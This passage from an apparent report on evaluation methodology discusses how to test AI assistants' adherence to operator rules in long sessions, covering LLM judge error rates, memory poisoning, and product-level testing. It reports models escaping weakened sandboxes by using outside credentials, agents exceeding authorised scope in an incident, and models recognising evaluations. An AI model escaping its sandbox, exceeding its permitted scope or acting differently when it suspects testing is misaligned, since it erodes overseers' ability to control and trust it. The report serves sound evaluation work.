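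### When a language model marks the results

A program can check an email address, but it can't easily determine whether a stored note means the same as the planted claim. Some memory systems reword text before saving it, so a search for the exact words will miss some entries. The tester can have a second model compare the two, as Dash and colleagues did. A note such as "supplier may have moved, check first" would be hard to classify because it keeps the claim but removes most of the danger.

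Such a judge makes two kinds of error. Let *s* be the share of real violations it catches, and *a* the share of clean runs it wrongly flags. If the true violation rate is *p*, the judge flags this share of all runs:

$$q=sp+a(1-p)$$

If 1% of runs contain violations, a judge that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 3% of clean runs will flag about 3.9% of all runs. About three quarters of those flags are false. The tester can solve the formula for the true rate *p*, but when violations are rare, the answer depends heavily on the false-alarm rate *a*. If *a* were 3.5% instead of 3%, the same 3.9% would mean a true rate of only 0.4%.

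It's more reliable for a person to read every flagged run, here about 12 out of 300, and a random sample of the others. The sample matters because missed violations make a result with no flags weaker evidence. If the judge misses one violation in five, it takes 373 runs without a flag to show that the true rate is below 1%, instead of the 299 needed if it misses none.

The judge's errors may also differ between conditions. Safety classifiers in the *LongGuard* tests missed more unsafe text as the input grew, so a judge that reads a whole 400,000-token session might make long sessions look safer than they are. The judge should receive only the relevant action or note, without a label showing which condition it came from.

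### Artificial sessions and suspicious models

Random words and encyclopaedia articles are easy to use as padding, but they don't compete with the rule being tested as hundreds of emails to and from suppliers do. Simulated memories have a similar weakness. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that MINJA's reported success rate of over 95% in planting entries came largely from idealised or controlled settings.

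Testers could instead replay real work. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent, and GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Maria's company could similarly replay sessions from consenting staff, using the imitation email tool. But few of those sessions would contain a forbidden request, so the tester would have to add one. The recorded messages were also replies to the old assistant, so they may not make sense if the new one answers differently.

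Realism also matters because models may recognise a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected an evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on a related behaviour, "verbalized metagaming", in which a model considers in its written reasoning how it will be graded or rewarded.

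An almost empty mailbox or a contractor named "Test User" could reveal to the model that it is being tested. The tester can remove such clues and then compare sessions in which the model says it suspects a test with sessions in which it doesn't. Suppose the model voices suspicion in 100 of 300 sessions and those have no violations, while the other 200 have six. The overall rate is 2%, but the rate without voiced suspicion is 3%, which may be closer to the rate in real work. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two groups may differ in other ways and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

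### The model and the product around it

Testing a model through its API leaves out much of what users get in a product. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests, in both single messages and longer conversations, compared with the same model without a system prompt. Testing the model alone would therefore have made the product look worse than it was. A harness that drops rules during compaction can make a product perform worse than the model does in such a test.

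The tested version of a model can also differ from the released one. According to thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the evaluation organisation METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released.

Pulipaka and colleagues checked their laboratory results in finished products by repeating 25 attacks in the web version of ChatGPT and 25 in Claude's, and 24 worked in each. Because they chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, the 96% success rate shows that those results carried over but doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed in general.

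Test results for a product also go out of date, as Microsoft found with memory-planting links. The company testing the product should therefore record the date, the model version and the harness settings with every result. It should repeat the test when the settings or any model changes, including the model that writes the summaries.

### What developers and institutes report

System cards, in which developers describe a model's tests, include many multi-turn conversations in 2026, mostly to test whether a user can gradually obtain harmful help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did better than Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons, worse in those about surveillance and influence operations, and about the same on child safety and mental health. Good behaviour over several turns in one area evidently doesn't guarantee it in another.

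Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to question the purpose of a worrying request earlier in the conversation than previous models did. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol even when the danger is implied by the wider context rather than stated. Both results are relevant to long sessions, but in such tests the user is the suspect. Maria is honest, and her company needs to know whether the assistant still applies an ordinary business rule on Thursday.

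Anthropic's sandbox test comes closer to the plan above. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and created more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. That made breaking the rule tempting, and the result was an observable action, namely the use of credentials or files outside the sandbox. Help Net Security gives the rates:

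| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is large, but the gap between the last two models is about four scenarios and could easily be chance.

An agent can be vulnerable even if no attack succeeds in a test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5's browser agent across 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent and Anthropic ran each once, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. That upper limit would be higher if many scenarios used similar attacks. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

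In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI reports that in a test based on the incident, GPT-6 Astra exceeded its authorised scope in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. How reassuring the 0% is depends on the number of runs. On 9 September, OpenAI added a similar caution to Astra's system card, saying that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

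Outside organisations also test models before release, as the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design did for the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Such tests can find problems that a developer missed, but testing the underlying model can't reveal that a customer's harness deletes typed rules or that its memory search returns another employee's notes.

None of these results measures how often an assistant breaks an operator's rule with 400,000 tokens of mail in its context, after compaction, or a week after a stranger's email has entered its memory. A developer could help by publishing violation counts for those conditions, with the number of independent sessions and the harness settings, but the figures would soon describe an older product. For example, OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, according to TecAdmin.
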